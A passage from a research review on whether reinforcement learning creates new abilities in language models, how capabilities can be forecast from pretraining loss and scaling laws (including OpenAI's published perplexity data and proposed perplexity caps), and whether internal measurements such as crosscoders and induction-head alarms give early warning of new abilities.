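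The team repeated the main experiment with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. After fine-tuning on single steps, the model rarely solved circuits that needed shortcuts, even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts per circuit. On 7 of 9 circuits, it also correctly used a type of shortcut that it had never needed in training, which is good evidence that it had learned more than a list of rewarded replacements.

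To write a shortcut, a network has to do in one step what it previously wrote out in several, so its internal computation has probably changed. But Abdulsalam and colleagues did not trace a circuit to confirm this. Also, a model that fails a problem 1,024 times could still have a success rate of up to about 0.3% on it.

### What counts as new

The two sides don't always mean the same thing by a new ability:

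| Study | Evidence | What would count as new |
|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Answers, and the probability of written solutions | Solving problems that the base model fails in many attempts |
| Venhoff and colleagues | Interventions on internal activity | Behaviour that steering can't bring out of the base model |
| Sun and colleagues | Answers | Solving a family of problems that the starting model always fails |
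| Yuan and colleagues | Answers | Combining known skills in ways the model could not before |
| Abdulsalam and colleagues | Each written step | Valid shortcuts that the starting model almost never writes |

Yue's and Sun's teams use nearly the same standard for what counts as a new ability, so they disagree mostly because they chose different tasks. Yuan's and Venhoff's teams, by contrast, use different standards. Yuan's team counts learning to combine two old skills as a new ability, while Venhoff's might count it as better timing of old behaviours.

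*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which a gain counts as new knowledge only if the base model finishes all eight of its attempts at a problem and gets every one wrong. Otherwise, the trained model may have learned only to finish within the token limit. Shortcuts would be new procedures, but many of the gains from them might fail this test, because a starting model with more tokens could perhaps reach the same answers by applying one rule at a time.

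### Changes inside the network

Several 2026 studies compare a model's features, which are recurring patterns of activity that an auxiliary network has learned to pick out, before and after training or follow them during it. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compares a base model with versions trained by fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning. In both Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning produced many features specific to the fine-tuned model, while reinforcement learning produced far fewer new features and mainly changed the strength of features shared with the base model. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that formatting features became stronger and content features weaker, while a set of reasoning features stayed stable. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports a similar contrast in circuits. At their best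 score on a new task, models kept 15.8 percentage points more of the base model's circuit after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) presents the main evidence for new features. It counts features whose association with reasoning words grew strongly under training on problems of one difficulty but not the others. There were 5 for easy problems, 4 for medium ones and 35 for hard ones. However, the researchers fitted their feature finder to a fully trained model, and a feature that grows may have been weakly present from the start. Training on hard problems gave the highest count but the worst results. In one comparison, it led to a score of 65.0% on a set of competition problems, against 72.2% for training on all the data.

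A representation may also change without affecting the answer. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examines a game in which X and O take turns. Reinforcement learning reorganised the middle layers' representation of whose turn it was, but steering along the direction that encoded the turn never made the model switch between X's moves and O's. Conversely, in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, scores rose while the model's internal signals of calculation errors stayed about equally easy to read at all 13 checkpoints.

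The internal evidence therefore favours selection, but most of it comes from ordinary maths training, where the models could already solve many of the problems. Sun and colleagues also expect reinforcement learning to sharpen existing skills in easier settings. Their case for discovery rests on problems the starting model could not solve at all, and the evidence there is behavioural. Intervening on checkpoints from the Manufactoria plateau could test whether a working mechanism was present before the jump.

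## Can the appearance of a capability be forecast from loss and from smaller models?

Developers can forecast a planned model's loss fairly well, and often its score on a test where smaller models already do better than chance. When all the smaller models score at chance, the best-known forecasting method works only up to about a fourfold increase in computing power. Nobody has a method for predicting which abilities a lower loss will bring if those abilities weren't listed in advance. Reinforcement learning makes forecasting even harder, because it can raise scores while the pretraining loss stays the same.

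### From computing power to loss, and from loss to score

The usual forecast has two steps. A developer first trains a series of small models, fits the scaling law L = E + a·C^(−b), and reads off the loss L of a larger model trained with computing power C. The developer then fits a second curve, which relates loss to the score on a task. For a test with four options per question, this second curve might be

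score = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(20(L − 2))).

| Loss | Score |
|---|---|
| 2.4 | 25% |
| 2.2 | 26% |
| 2.1 | 34% |
| 2.0 | 63% |
| 1.9 | 91% |
| 1.8 | 99% |

A developer whose best model has a loss of 2.2 can't tell where this curve turns. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model that guesses could easily score 26% by luck. Closer to the turn, a small error in the predicted loss causes a large error in the predicted score. If the scaling law predicts a loss of 1.95 but the model reaches 1.99, the forecast score is 80% and the actual score is 66%.

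The first step also depends on the training recipe staying the same. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. At the largest budget they tried, the improvement in data was equivalent to using 12.0 times as much computing power, and the improvement in model design to using 3.7 times as much. They measured this on fairly easy benchmarks because comparing the loss of models trained on different data would have been unfair. A curve fitted to an old recipe would badly underestimate the performance of models trained with a new one, so the developer has to train the small models again.

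The second step assumes that the relationship between loss and score keeps the same shape as loss falls. Du and colleagues found that it doesn't on exam questions and school maths, where scores stay at chance until loss drops below a threshold. A line fitted only to models with loss above that threshold would predict chance scores at every lower loss too.

### GPT-4's coding score

The best-known successful forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI recorded predictions of its performance on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. OpenAI extrapolated from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, 2025).

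OpenAI did not predict the plain percentage of problems solved. For each problem, it took the share of a model's attempts that passed the tests, and fitted

average of −ln(pass rate) = α·C^(−k),

where α and k are constants. On this scale, going from 1% to 10% on a problem counts as much as going from 10% to 100%, so early progress is visible long before a model becomes reliable. The company left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction was very accurate for the group it published in detail and nearly as good for most of the others, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

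The formula fails if a model never solves a problem, because the logarithm of zero is infinite. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the series solved at least once, given enough attempts. The result shows that a developer can predict how fast an existing ability will become reliable over a very large range of computing power, but it doesn't cover abilities the small models lack.

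The same report describes a task, called hindsight neglect, on which extrapolation would have wrongly predicted a decline. The model has to judge whether a bet was sensible when it was made, even if it turned out badly. Earlier models got worse at this as they grew, but GPT-4 got almost everything right.

### Fitting the score directly

Krajewski and colleagues, most of whom work at Apple, think the middle step does more harm than good. Their alternative predicts the score Q straight from computing power:

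−ln Q = A / C^α

Scores on multiple-choice tests are first rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect result is 1. With four options, a score of 40% becomes 0.2.

This power law produces an S-shaped curve. Suppose α is 0.3 and the smallest model has a rescaled score of 5%. Each tenfold increase in computing power then halves −ln Q, so the score rises to 22%, 47%, 69% and then 83%. The largest gain is in the middle, from 22% to 47%, even though the same power law applies throughout.

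The team trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They fitted the law to the smaller runs and predicted the results of runs that used up to 6.7 times as much computing power. When they compared methods, the direct law was off by 2.0% of the score on average, and two versions of the two-step method were off by 6.4–6.7%. The paper's separate list of results by benchmark gives a higher average error for the direct law, 4.7%. Errors in that list range from 0.6% on a set of science questions to 13.4% on a recent programming test, where scores were so low that the error was only about 1.5 points.

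They attribute the two-step method's poor results to compounding errors. The second curve can fit the small models closely and still extrapolate badly because it magnifies small errors in the predicted loss. That explanation seems right, but the comparison used one family of models trained with one recipe. Loss could still be more useful for comparing models trained with different recipes.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the law only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. The law therefore can't be used to predict when performance on a task will first rise above chance, only how it will improve afterwards. They acknowledge that forecasts are reliable only above a certain amount of computing power, which differs from task to task. That amount also depends on the training data. When they trained a second set of models on ordinary web text,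 performance on code and mathematics stayed at chance throughout.

Performance on their twelve benchmarks may also be easier to predict than on most. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed published results in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. In 39% of cases, task performance improved along a straight line as loss fell, after a simple transformation of the score. In the others, performance jumped, got worse, moved up and down, or showed no clear trend. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment, such as measuring the loss on different text, could change the pattern completely.

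The two results are compatible. A straight line is a stricter standard than Apple's S-shaped curve, and Krajewski and colleagues controlled their training recipe, while Lourie and colleagues used existing experiments. But a forecaster doesn't know beforehand whether a new task belongs to the well-behaved 39%, and smooth results on twelve popular tests offer only modest reassurance about another test.

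### Tasks on which small models are still guessing

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tackled the harder problem of predicting whether a future model would beat chance on a task when given a few examples in the prompt, even though every available model still performed at chance.

They found that finetuning moves the point of emergence. If researchers train small models further on examples of the task, the models rise above chance at a smaller size than they would with prompting alone, and more examples move that point further. The forecast uses this regularity:

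1. Finetune several small models, each on different amounts of task data.
2. Record the pretraining loss at which the finetuned models begin to beat chance, for each amount of data.
3. Fit a curve to how that point moves, and extend it back to the tiny amount of data that a prompt contains.

The curve then gives the loss at which a model should be able to do the task without finetuning. The team tested this on MMLU, school maths problems, common-sense questions and judgements of grammar. Larger open models had already shown the jump on these tasks, so the team could check its predictions. In some cases, it correctly predicted whether models with up to four times as much training compute would beat chance.

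A fourfold range is small compared with the thirteenfold gap in model size within which GPT-3's addition ability jumped. The method also needs a test and training examples for the ability, so it only works for abilities someone has already thought of. A forecast for a single training run can also fail by chance, because near the threshold the random seed may determine whether the run acquires the ability.

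Still, unlike the GPT-4 and Apple results, this is a forecast of emergence in the proper sense. It works because finetuning gives the small models a measurable success rate on a task where prompting does not.

### OpenAI publishes its loss

Outsiders had very little data on the loss of leading commercial models until OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's data in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from the much simpler process of training a model to predict a very large body of data, so researchers should track progress in prediction.

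The numbers are log-perplexities of base models, measured before any reinforcement learning, on one fixed dataset that OpenAI kept out of training. They use the natural logarithm, so e^(−loss) gives the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) of the correct next token. The post also connects levels of loss with abilities, which 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, lists:

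| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability linked to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to a series of long-open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further abilities, not yet known |

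The typical token probability rose by only ten percentage points from GPT-3.5 to the model that solved open problems, but a small average gain can include large gains on rare tokens.

The last row is hard to interpret because nobody knows the lowest achievable loss, which is E in the scaling law. Reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 44% of the remaining avoidable loss if E is 0.60 for this dataset, but only 15% if E is 0.30. Pachocki names this unknown minimum as one of the metric's weaknesses.

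He proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Loss is attractive for this purpose because developers don't need a list of dangerous abilities to set a limit on it. Such a limit would, in principle, also hold back abilities that nobody has thought to test, which a limit based on benchmarks would miss.

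Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support such limits but point out that a company could cheat. A model that never writes the letter Z gives zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. Subtler tricks would be harder for an auditor to catch. They also worry that companies would keep finding better training methods under a cap and then advance very quickly once it was lifted.

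### A sudden bend in the curve

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the data two days later. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the dataset came from OpenAI's own codebase and the series covers 13 models. They fitted two straight lines to loss against release date. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

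A forecast depends heavily on which of these two slopes it uses. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at the new rate and more than three years at the old one.

The chart doesn't show which slope to use, because it plots loss against time. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Sebastian Raschka (2026), who writes textbooks on language models, welcomes the data as proof that pretraining hasn't stalled, but would like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis. Without it, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether loss fell because the company used more computation under the same scaling law or because a better training recipe changed the law.

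The pseudonymous commentator gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years, as was widely reported, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power at once. If so, the steep line shows a company catching up, and extending it into 2027 would be a mistake. This explanation fits what is publicly known about the timing, though gw doesn't claim to be sure of it.

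Anthropic's data give some support to this reading. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, and it had kept falling during the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different datasets, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Techkoll also puts METR's estimate of OpenAI's speed-up at about four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted.

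### Doubts about the measurement

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, collects several objections in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The most technical one is that OpenAI changed its tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this.

The correction matters because log-perplexity is an average per token. Suppose a model predicts a file of 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, for a total loss of 225. A new tokeniser cuts the same file into 225 longer tokens. A model with the same total loss now has an average loss of 1.00 per token, even though it predicts the file equally well. Longer tokens would make newer models look worse than they are, and could account for some of the flat stretch after GPT-4. They wouldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless the tokeniser changed again. Dividing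 the total loss by the number of characters avoids the problem.

OpenAI also admits that the held-out dataset is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but can't rule out. Ord also objects that recent models train on more code, so they would improve on a test made of code even if they improved less elsewhere.

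The long period when loss hardly moved is a bigger problem for forecasts than any of this. Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Someone forecasting from the loss curve alone would have expected little progress in those years, but OpenAI's models learned to reason at length before answering and improved greatly at mathematics and programming.

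GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a combined measure of capability, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, rightly says that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

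### How much can improve while loss stays the same?

Vladimir Ivanov, a researcher at the AI safety group Aether, tried to put a number on this with open models, whose weights anyone can download. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. For each, he measured the perplexity of the base model on text published after all the models' training data ended, with a correction for different tokenisers. He then fitted

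capability = constant + b₁ × (log-perplexity) + b₂ × (release date),

where capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. The coefficient b₂ shows how much models improve over time if their perplexity stays the same.

Progress at fixed perplexity was 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models of the period improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so progress at fixed perplexity was 52% as fast (35–75%). Ivanov concludes that capping perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, if closed models behave like open ones, which he calls far from given.

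His result also answers one of Ord's objections. Perplexities on code, web text and a mixture of other material were strongly correlated, and he got nearly the same estimate from each. OpenAI's choice of code may therefore matter less than it seems, at least when the dataset is large enough.

The estimate is a useful first attempt, and the formula accounted for 90% of the variation between models. But the sample has only 19 models, several from the same laboratories. The release date also stands in for everything that improved over those 18 months, including reinforcement learning, finetuning data and the use of longer answers. Because every model in the sample was a reasoning model, the figure leaves out the gain from introducing that kind of training, which was large. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four capability measures. A one-off jump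 for reasoning models, followed by a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models, described the data best.

Techkoll reports that the reverse mismatch appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster but Epoch's index and a similar one from METR kept rising at the same pace. METR's researchers hypothesize that while loss was flat, models improved mainly by making better use of additional output tokens, and that later gains came more from better pretraining, so overall progress stayed steady. If they are right, a forecast would need to account for both loss and how well models use output tokens, and a scaling law predicts only the loss.

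### Loss, novelty and the particular ability

People in this debate often conflate three predictions. The first is that a model trained with a given compute budget will reach a particular loss, such as 0.69. Scaling laws predict this well while the training recipe stays fixed, but the bend in OpenAI's curve shows how far off a forecast can be when the recipe or the use of compute changes.

A bolder prediction is that something new will appear at that loss. Pachocki's evidence, the sequence of abilities in OpenAI's own models, is suggestive. But he matched the abilities to loss levels afterwards, in a series where nearly everything improved with time. The models that solved open mathematical problems had a lower loss than GPT-4 but had also gone through far more reinforcement learning, so a loss of 0.76 may have been necessary for those results but not sufficient.

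An experiment could separate the two by applying the same reinforcement learning to base models with different losses. The work on OLMo-2 checkpoints did this on a small scale and found that the same checkpoint was ready for one task but not for another. So a lower loss probably does make new abilities available, though different abilities become available at different points.

The last prediction, which ability will appear, matters most for safety, but forecasters have a poor record on it. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, observes that nobody predicted which capabilities would arrive at which level of OpenAI's chart. The chart shows an average, which is a bad guide to specific abilities because the same fall of 0.07 could come from slightly better guesses on every line of code or much better guesses on a few difficult ones.

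Pachocki expects that people will not have tests for some of the capabilities that appear between a loss of 0.68 and 0.70. That may well be true, but it makes the forecast almost impossible to refute, since any impressive result in that range would seem to confirm it. OpenAI made a forecast for GPT-4 that was easier to refute, because it recorded an expected result on named programming problems before seeing the finished model. A comparable forecast for the next range of loss would have to name tasks that current models fail and give the loss at which models should start to succeed at them.

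## Can measurements inside a model give earlier warning?

Measurements inside a model can give earlier warning when researchers already know which mechanism to look for. In small transformers, the formation of one attention head predicted when induction would appear in each training run. When the mechanism is unknown, internal measurements have so far described training better than they have predicted it, and none has predicted a jump in a large language model's abilities in advance.

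Internal measurements could give early warning because they sometimes change before the score does, as the Fourier circuit, grammatical attention and quiet features all did. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) reports another case. An internal signal that depended on a question's content reached 93.25, above the threshold of 89.5 set beforehand, while the model still answered only 2.5% of new two-step questions correctly. However, this signal was measured at only one point in training, and an early signal is a useful warning only if the ability nearly always follows.

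### The order in which abilities appear

One way to forecast a model's next ability is to look at the order in which earlier models learned. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* tests whether that order is stable. The researchers wrote 53 simple tasks, covering word forms, translation, facts, logic and arithmetic, and built 38 composite tasks by chaining simple operations:

| Task | Input | Answer |
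|---|---|---|
| Simple: give the "-ing" form | run | running |
| Simple: translate from Spanish | hola | hello |
| Composite: "-ing" form, in capitals | run | RUNNING |
| Composite: translate from Spanish, then reverse | hola | olleh |

The study covered ten models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, from four families (Pythia, OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and LLM360), with about 20 checkpoints per model. A task counted as learned at the first checkpoint where the model got more than 80% of answers exactly right.

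The models learned the tasks at different times but in a similar order. Copying came early, followed by changes of case, then word forms, then translation, and the harder tasks were spread out after that. Across the 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation averaged 0.81 and was never below 0.64, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

The agreement depends on using a fixed pass mark. When "learned" meant reaching 80% of a model's own best score, the average correlation fell to 0.50. That standard is a poor test of ability, since a model that never scores above 10% would meet it at 8%. But the fixed pass mark may overstate the agreement. Tasks that a model never learned all tied for last place in its order, so tasks too hard for most of the models would have raised the correlation.

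In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task appeared no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 it came before one part, and in 3 before both. All three of the latter involved giving a first letter, and they may result from the test design, because the simple version showed the model a sentence while the composites mostly showed it one word. The usual order fits theories in which skills depend on components, but the quantization model predicts it too, since French words in capitals are rarer in text than French words in general.

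A developer could use this order as a rough schedule to check whether a new model is ahead or behind. The order gives no dates, though, and covers only tasks that earlier models have learned.

### Predicting a learning curve from function vectors

The same researchers also tried to predict whole learning curves from the models' internal activity. They represented each task by its function vector. In the original method, from *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), this vector comes only from the outputs of function-vector heads.

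The learning-order study used such heads for only one of the nine models in this part of the work. For the other eight, it averaged the model's entire activity at one layer, just before the answer. That average can also include information unrelated to the task.

The prediction for a held-out composite task has two steps:

1. Measure how similar its vector is to every other task's vector, using exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the vectors and σ is a constant.
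2. At each checkpoint, estimate the held-out task's accuracy from the other tasks' accuracy, giving similar tasks more influence.

Suppose the held-out task has a similarity of 0.7 to a translation task and 0.3 to a capitals task, and those two are unrelated. If the model gets 60% on translation and 90% on capitals at some checkpoint, the estimate for the held-out task is about 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 90 = 69%. The full method, kernel ridge regression, also adjusts for tasks that resemble one another.

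The researchers tested this on 26 composite tasks, after dropping those on which accuracy barely changed, mostly tasks that required reversed text. The average R² was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model, and the average error was between 7 and 20 percentage points. For translating French into English in capital letters, the prediction for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model was off by less than 2 points.

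R² here is a squared correlation, so it measures whether the predicted curve has the right shape. A prediction that was always 30 points too low would still score a perfect 1. When the researchers predicted from simple tasks alone, the errors grew to between 19 and 32 points, but R² fell only moderately in most models and rose in two. Simple tasks therefore helped to predict when a composite task would improve, but were a poor guide to how well the model would perform on it.

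The method estimates a curve that nobody measured, which could save some testing, but it doesn't forecast later performance. The researchers computed each vector only from prompts that the model had answered correctly, so the model must already have been able to do the task. The estimate for a checkpoint also uses other tasks' scores at that same checkpoint. To make a forecast, researchers could use the vectors from a finished model to predict when a new model will learn the task.

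### Following features through training

Another approach tracks the features that an auxiliary network picks out. A network fitted to one checkpoint may not work on another. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) found that a network fitted to the final output weights of Pythia-160M failed on early checkpoints. But if a separate network is fitted to each checkpoint, nothing links a feature at one checkpoint to the same feature at the next.

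A crosscoder solves this by describing many checkpoints with one shared list of features. It approximates the activity at checkpoint θ on a piece of text x as

activity at θ ≈ f₁(x)·d₁(θ) + f₂(x)·d₂(θ) + … + a constant.

Here f₁(x), which is the same for every checkpoint, is how active the first feature is on that text, and d₁(θ) is the direction that represents the feature at checkpoint θ. Training penalises unnecessary activity, so the direction shrinks to almost nothing at checkpoints where the feature doesn't exist. Its length therefore measures how strongly the feature has formed.

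*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) fitted crosscoders to 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Some features, mostly for single tokens, existed before training and gradually weakened. Most others began to form around step 1,000. In the larger model, features that depend on the previous token arose between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features and features that respond to the wider context mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

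Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appear in Pythia at about step 1,000, so the induction features came much later than the heads. This may be because a head can copy any token, while the features can be more specialised, such as a feature for variable names used earlier in a program.

The loss was a poor guide to when features formed. It fell fastest while the model was learning how often tokens and pairs of tokens occur, before most features had formed. A feature's complexity was only a slightly better guide. A language model rated 100 features from simple to complex, and the ratings correlated at 0.31 with how late the features peaked, accounting for about a tenth of the variation in timing. Some features formed abruptly and others gradually.

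Ge and colleagues also connected features to behaviour. On sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", removing a few dozen features disrupted the choice of verb, and keeping only a few dozen preserved it. Features for plural nouns formed before features that mark the end of a phrase such as "near the desk". Each of three features was the most important at a different time, so someone watching only one of them could have mistaken its decline for a loss of the ability.

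*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports that features also kept changing after accuracy had levelled off, shifting from detecting particular tokens to detecting grammatical categories. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) describes thresholds in both training time and model size at which features representing particular subjects appear.

These histories are retrospective, because a crosscoder fitted partway through a run could show only the features that had formed by then. The memory and computation a crosscoder requires also grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints.

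### Looking for a known mechanism

The same problem affects most progress measures. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers usually work out the mechanism in a trained model, design a measure for it, and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. Restricted and excluded loss both came about this way. A developer who doesn't know how a model will do a new task can't know which frequencies, heads or features to watch.

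This is less of an obstacle when the same mechanism forms in one model after another. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) used the previous-token head to predict when induction would appear, because an induction circuit needs that head. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the seed, and induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. An alarm based on the previous-token head went off a median of 975 steps before induction appeared, and the order of the alarms across runs almost perfectly matched the order in which induction appeared. A threshold on training loss, chosen with hindsight, predicted the order equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice.

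Howe then fixed the rule and tested it on new runs. The 300-step forecast window contained the jump in all 10 runs with a wider model and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. But halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the jump. Howe therefore switched to a proportional rule, under which induction is expected at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm. After an alarm at step 5,000, for example, the window runs from step 5,550 to step 6,800. This rule was right in all five runs of a further blind test.

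Howe also checked for false alarms in runs where the model could not learn induction, because the text had no repetition or the model had only one layer. The alarm did not go off in these runs. Howe then designed a language in which attending to the previous token was useful for another reason, and the alarm went off in all ten runs where induction was impossible. These false alarms disappeared when the alarm also required an early sign of copying in the model's output. Across all the experiments, the combined alarm gave no false alarms in 33 runs where induction was impossible, which is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 9%.

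This is the best evidence that internal measurements can give advance warning of a jump, but it covers one ability with a well-understood component. Public checkpoints of Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2 show the same sequence in larger models. Researchers can't use them to test forecasts for individual runs, because Pythia's checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000 fall on either side of the jump, too far apart to date it precisely.

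### Measures that don't need a known mechanism

A general measure could in principle warn of an ability that nobody had thought of. The local learning coefficient is the best-known candidate, but Barez and colleagues report that nobody has yet used it to predict a transition before it happened.

Another general measure, studied by Howe, shows why such a test matters. In grokking experiments, its signal seemed to appear 34,200 steps before the improvement. When Howe repeated the test with the rules fixed in advance, the measure raised false alarms and turned out to respond largely to Howe's changes to the training method rather than to the coming improvement.

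Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, had more success with a different target, predicting which features in two Pythia models would last and become important. They based their predictions on the pattern of when features were active at step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. Given one of these future "carrier" features and one other feature, the method ranked the carrier higher about 80% of the time. Removing all 51 carriers from the 160-million-parameter model raised its loss by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for a similar number of less persistent features. Some of a model's later structure is therefore visible very early. But the method doesn't predict what the model will be able to do, and the researchers tested it on the same two models they had fitted it to.

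False alarms are also a bigger problem for a general search. A developer who watched 1,000 features, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would expect about 50 of them. Even a reliable general measure might show only that something was about to change, and the developer would still have to find out what.

### Testing between checkpoints

Barez and colleagues conclude that testing a model for dangerous abilities during training offers "limited assurance about the final model", because a little more training can add an ability. Internal findings can also go out of date. A probe fitted at one checkpoint works less well at another, and an explanation that is correct at one checkpoint may fail later, as when induction heads turn into function-vector heads. Developers who find that a dangerous mechanism is absent or inactive therefore have to check again as training continues.

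The interval between tests matters too. Suppose an ability appears 60% of the way through a training run and a component it depends on forms at 50%, roughly the ratio Howe found. Tests at 40% and 60% would give no warning, while tests every 5% would leave some time to respond.

Barez and colleagues describe several measurements that developers could make at each checkpoint:

| Measurement | What it can reveal | What it requires |
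|---|---|---|
| A continuous score for one ability | Improvement before answers become reliable | A test for that ability |
| Loss on individual examples, grouped by when it falls | Skills hidden by the average loss | Repeated measurements on the same examples |
| A progress measure | A known mechanism forming | An analysis of that mechanism in an earlier model |
| The learning coefficient of each attention head | Heads taking on different roles | Heavy computation (so far shown only in toy models) |

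Grouping examples by their loss is especially useful because it doesn't require a list of abilities to look for. But it can reveal a skill only once the model has started to learn it, so it helps detect skills early more than it helps forecast them.

A developer could also continue training from one checkpoint several times, with the data in a different order each time. The share of continuations that gain an ability would be an estimate of the chance that the main run will gain it. Researchers have found that continuations from early checkpoints can reach quite different solutions, while those from later checkpoints tend to reach closely related ones. For a frontier model, running several continuations would be very expensive unless they were short.

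Barez and colleagues propose that developers set an acceptable range for each measurement in advance and plan how to respond if a measurement falls outside it. Developers might change the training data or return to an earlier checkpoint, then test again whether the ability comes back. Nobody has published a system that does all of this at scale, but researchers have tried individual steps. In one case, they filtered material related to biological hazards out of the training text for models with 6.9 billion parameters, and the models did not acquire the targeted knowledge. Such filtering works only for hazards that developers can recognise in the training text beforehand.
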